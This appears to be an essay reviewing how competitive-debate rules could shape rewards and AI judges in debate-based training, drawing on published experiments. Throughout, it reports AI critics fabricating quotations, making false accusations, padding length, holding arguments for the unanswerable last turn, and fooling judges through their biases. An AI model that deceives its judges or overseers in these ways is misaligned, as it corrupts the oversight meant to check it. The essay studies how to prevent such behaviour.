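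The imagined voter is harder to fool. The voter gives A half a point for each minor claim, nothing for the absurd claim about reservoirs and five points for the invented claim about clay. Without the clay claim, A would lose seven points to four. Training on this score would teach A to drop the absurd claim, which only uses up words, and to invent more claims like the one about clay.

Under the third score, A gets credit for lowering the judge's confidence that the valley would leak from 70% to 60%, even though the judge still gives the right answer. This rule reinforces whatever makes the judge doubt their starting view. If A could choose its side, it would also have a reason to pick the answer the judge doubted, because the judge would have further to move.

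Only a reward based on the known answer favours B. It reinforces being right but not arguing well, since B would have earned the same reward by inventing a survey or saying nothing.

An obvious fix is to reward a system for convincing the judge of the answer known to be correct. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a critic that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict on fixed solutions. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong became accurate, so a critic could learn to tell them apart. But learning to convince the judge was slow, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent and hard to change.

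The judge's starting belief is a poor reward on its own, but researchers should still record it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that a judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it already. In the reservoir example, a researcher who looked only at the final answer would count the debate as a success, even though it left the judge less sure of the truth.

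### The rules compared

The suggestions in the last column are for factual questions.

| Rule | What it does in a tournament | Suggested use in a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised listener | Keeps the judge's tastes out of the result | Keep the resistance to sophistry, and test for it |
| Suppressed specialist knowledge | Protects teams from a judge's private beliefs | Drop it, but let both systems dispute what the judge thinks it knows |
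| Credit for unanswered claims | Stops judges from supplying rebuttals | Drop it, and treat silence as no evidence |
| Plausibility threshold | Lets teams ignore absurd claims | Set it by measuring both kinds of mistake |
| Penalties for false evidence | Makes quotations trustworthy | Keep them, and make them heavier |
| Swapped sides | Evens out the luck of the draw | Use them mainly to test the judge |
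| Panels | Reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes | Keep them, with different models as judges |
| Reasons for the decision | Lets debaters learn from a result | Keep them, and check them |

### What should the judge know?

WUDC warns judges not to reward speakers for being clever or funny, or for having a familiar accent. An AI judge can have other biases, such as favoring length and bold text, and asking it to imagine a voter who sees through sophistry does not remove them. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques until they were winning on almost every problem. The researchers then capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Developers can test for such biases by giving the judge plain and showy versions of the same argument and comparing the scores.

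On a factual question, telling a knowledgeable judge to ignore what it knows would be a serious mistake. If a system could win with a false turnout figure, it would learn over thousands of rounds to invent claims just obscure enough that the imagined voter wouldn't recognize them as false.

Judges' beliefs are sometimes wrong, though, and a system would learn to repeat their mistakes if that earned it a reward. The judge could guard against this by announcing any outside fact it plans to rely on and letting both systems dispute it with sources before the verdict. Pausing for this would be impractical in a tournament round but is feasible in software.

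Researchers sometimes need an ignorant judge to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge. That seems safer than asking a strong model to pretend to be ignorant, since nobody can be sure how well it is pretending.

### Silence and implausible claims

A tournament can fairly penalize a team for failing to answer an argument. An AI judge has to decide whether the argument is true, and an opponent's silence is weak evidence of that if the opponent had a word limit or didn't know the answer. In *Writeup*, an account of 2019 research at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues trace the obfuscated-arguments problem to a rule that treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it.

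Barnes and colleagues had a better rule for objections. A debater had to either challenge an objection or concede it, and a conceded objection became part of that debater's own argument. The judge learns more from an explicit concession than from silence, because the debater has at least considered the point. A concession still doesn't prove the point true, since two dishonest debaters could agree on something false. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that at least one debater was honest.

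If silence proves nothing, the judge has more to check, and some judges don't check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. They compared this with having the first model defend its solution unopposed. The critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two. In those two combinations, the judges checked much less when there was a critic, and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. The critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and five combinations are too few to show which problem mattered more.

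British Parliamentary judges discount unanswered claims that are wildly implausible. An AI judge needs a similar threshold, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measures the effects of setting it too low or too high. With the default threshold, judges rewarded wrong answers, and the models they trained learned between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. With a much stricter threshold, the models learned about one per 100. But per 100 new questions, they then withheld between 20 and 44 answers that they had known before training.

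Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. The figures for the stricter threshold suggest that withholding rewards can also do a lot of harm. Which mistake is worse depends on how the system will be used. A developer might accept many refusals from a system that advises on drug doses, but not from one that answers quiz questions.

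### Making lies expensive

Penalties for false evidence carry over best from debate to AI rewards, because they already depend on more than how convincing a speech was. Kenton and colleagues' experiments show why a reward needs them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. It also falsely claimed that the other player had misread the problem. A simple program could have caught the invented quotations by searching the solution for them.

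The penalty for inventing quotations has to be large enough to make honesty the better strategy. Suppose a system wins 50% of its debates honestly, and would win 70% by inventing a quotation that nobody catches. If the program catches one invention in ten and the system then loses the debate, it still wins 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), which is more than it would win honestly. To change that, the developers have to catch more than about 29% of inventions or add a penalty beyond the lost debate. If they still catch only one in ten, they need to deduct more than 1.3 additional wins each time.

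In high-school policy debate, a team can lose the whole tournament for distorting evidence. Under the rules of the National Speech & Debate Association, a team that formally accuses its opponents of breaking the evidence rules also loses the round if the judge finds no violation. A reward for AI critics should include a similar penalty, since a critic that loses nothing by making false accusations will make them whenever the judge might believe them. The penalty shouldn't apply to honest mistakes about difficult questions, or critics will stop raising real doubts.

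### Sides, panels and reasons

Switching sides makes a tournament fair, but rewarding an AI system under that rule on factual questions would train it to defend false answers about half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the critic agree with the solution and allowing both systems to win. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the critic could win only by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Some critics were told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often conceded at first, but by the end of training they rarely did and behaved just like critics told to attack.

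Even so, training with a critic that always attacked worked better than training without one. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained alone and 77.3% for one rewarded directly for correct answers. It also stayed near its best as training continued, while the model trained alone got worse. This is good evidence for rewarding opposition, at least in mathematics. But a single model learned both roles, so the model that solved problems more reliably also learned to nitpick.

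Swapping sides is more useful for testing a judge. Researchers can run the same debate twice, with the systems exchanging answers the second time. If the same system wins both times, the judge is probably rewarding its skill. If the same answer wins both times, the judge is responding to the answer, which could be because it is correct or because the judge is prejudiced. Researchers can find out which by using questions with known answers.

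World Schools debate assigns three judges to a round, and each votes independently (WSDC, 2021). This rule is worth copying because a split vote can show developers that a case is close or that something has fooled one of the judges. Developers would lose that information if the judges first agreed on a verdict. Kenton and colleagues instead asked the same judge eight times and averaged its verdicts. If a trick fools that judge three times out of four, averaging only makes the reward for the trick more consistent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests combining several judges or prompts and updating the judge during training.

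WSDC also expects judges to be able to justify their decisions. Debaters use the reasons to improve, but most training methods give the model only a number, so the reasons are mainly useful to developers, who can see whether the judge checked a claim or only repeated it. In the experiment without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the model learned to fool it. Even without knowing the correct answers, a developer reading them would have had some warning, though a judge can write a long, careful explanation for a bad decision.

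### What researchers have taken from competitive debate

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from competitive debate and have also hired debaters. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about his experiments with human debaters, Julian Michael says his team hired half of New York University's debate team.

Barnes and colleagues took a warning from policy debate, where attacking a case and building one are not equally easy. In their early debates, honest debaters did worse when they had to attack a misleading case than when they could present their own. The team therefore had the two debaters argue simultaneously, each making a case and attacking the other's.

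They also developed a kind of cross-examination that human debaters can't use. One of their physics questions involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A dishonest debater could talk about "the iceberg" and decide later whether that included the air, depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked. Under the new rule, the honest debater could ask a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it was clear which answer would be convenient. The dishonest debater then had to either stay consistent, which exposed the flaw in the argument, or give contradictory answers that the honest debater could show to the judge.

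*suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a former policy debater, proposes borrowing more rules from competitive debate. Some AI models acting as critics had learned to save their best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. Policy debate deals with this by banning new arguments in the last four speeches. The post also recommends cross-examination and suggests limiting tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of speaking time. It warns that models might compress their language to fit the limit, as debaters began talking faster to fit theirs.

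In the comments, two people who had debated and worked on AI debate were more sceptical. David Africa, a champion parliamentary debater, thought competitive debating revealed more about how AI debate could fail than about its promise. He had seen debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges rewarded them, and had seen something similar in his own AI experiments. Elasky agreed, and pointed out that theorists want debate to search an argument too large for anyone to state in full, while a human team has to present its whole case in the first speeches. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an example of that theoretical work, offers a simpler alternative to the prover-estimator protocol, with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems, and draws little on tournament rules.

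Elasky still suggested some practical rules. Each side could set out its full case at the start and later add only direct replies to something new. Another option, from Barnes and Christiano's work, is to let a debater give up part of its reward in exchange for another round, so that it can answer a false claim made in the last speech. The first rule seems easier to adopt, because a judge can enforce it without knowing who is right.

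### A dataset of judged debates

To build better AI judges, researchers need to know what persuades human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, observe that existing datasets usually record the dialogue, the evidence or the verdict, but rarely all three. For example, Tiwari and colleagues collected debates with official rankings and a score for each of 256 speeches, but these don't show which piece of evidence persuaded the judges.

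The proposed dataset would link three kinds of record for each debate. The first is a full transcript in order that identifies each speaker and their role and marks interruptions and laughter. The second is every piece of evidence, with its source, the passage quoted and ratings of its quality and use. The third is the judge's decision and written reasons, with a note of the judge's expertise. The debaters could be people, language models or one of each. Human debaters would hand over their evidence even if nobody asked for it during the round. In mixed debates, both sides would draw on the same fixed set of evidence so that a model with internet access would have no advantage.

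Liu and colleagues want to use the data to study biases such as anchoring, where the first thing a judge hears has too much influence, and the halo effect, where a speaker's reputation makes a weak argument look better. They also hope to train debaters that work well with realistic judges. This second aim is risky because a model that can predict a judge's biases could exploit them.

This is still a plan, and no data has been collected. Pitre and Joshi had earlier outlined a cheaper approach in *A Proposal For An Interactive Parliamentary Debate Adjudication System*, in which a system learns to give verdicts and feedback by asking human judges questions. Either approach could produce a system that imitates human judges well, including their mistakes. To be useful for rewards, the dataset would also need some questions with known answers and a record of what each judge believed before the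 debate. Researchers could then distinguish the features of a debate that change judges' minds from those that make judges more accurate.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Nobody has an answer key for whether 16-year-olds should vote. A developer could make one from a poll or the company's own view, but the reward would then train a system to promote that opinion. Rewarding whichever side the judge agrees with would likewise train the system to promote the judge's opinion.

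The case for keeping a persuasiveness score is strongest for questions with no known answer. Developers can score an argument by how far it should move an imagined voter who listens carefully and has no settled view, which rewards clear reasons and good replies without choosing a side. The imagined voter suits these questions much better than factual ones, where staying neutral means ignoring a known answer.

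The debate rule of swapping sides can also work for contested questions. A system can argue for a lower voting age in one session and against it in the next without having to defend a known falsehood. Suppose one system scores 80 arguing for the change and 40 arguing against it, while another scores 65 and 60. A reward based on each system's weaker side would favour the second, which is less likely to push users one way. Developers shouldn't use this reward for every contested question, because some have much better arguments on one side, and a system that had to make both sides sound equally good would mislead people.

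Contested questions also involve factual claims, such as the one about turnout among 16- and 17-year-olds. Developers should check these first and give no credit for persuasiveness that depends on a false claim. Otherwise, invented statistics will raise the persuasiveness score here as well.

It is uncertain whether this would work in training. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when the question has no correct answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, models trained by judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with a stronger judge by learning to write answers that fooled it. These answers also scored highly on a widely used benchmark.

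More detailed scores might make it easier to notice when a system is learning to please the judge instead of reasoning better. In *This House Debates AI*, researchers had Meta's Llama 3.1 model debate 20 experienced people in 100 written debates. Five people independently rated each debate, choosing a winner and giving marks from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The researchers used the marks to measure ability, but developers could also use separate marks when training a model. If its overall score rises while its marks for reasoning stay flat, it is probably learning to please the judge.

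Rewarding a system for convincing an imagined listener is also safer than rewarding it for changing real users' minds, which would encourage it to learn each person's fears and loyalties and exploit them. Many users who ask about the voting age want help deciding rather than a speech. For them, a developer could reward answers by how well readers can afterwards explain the best argument on each side.
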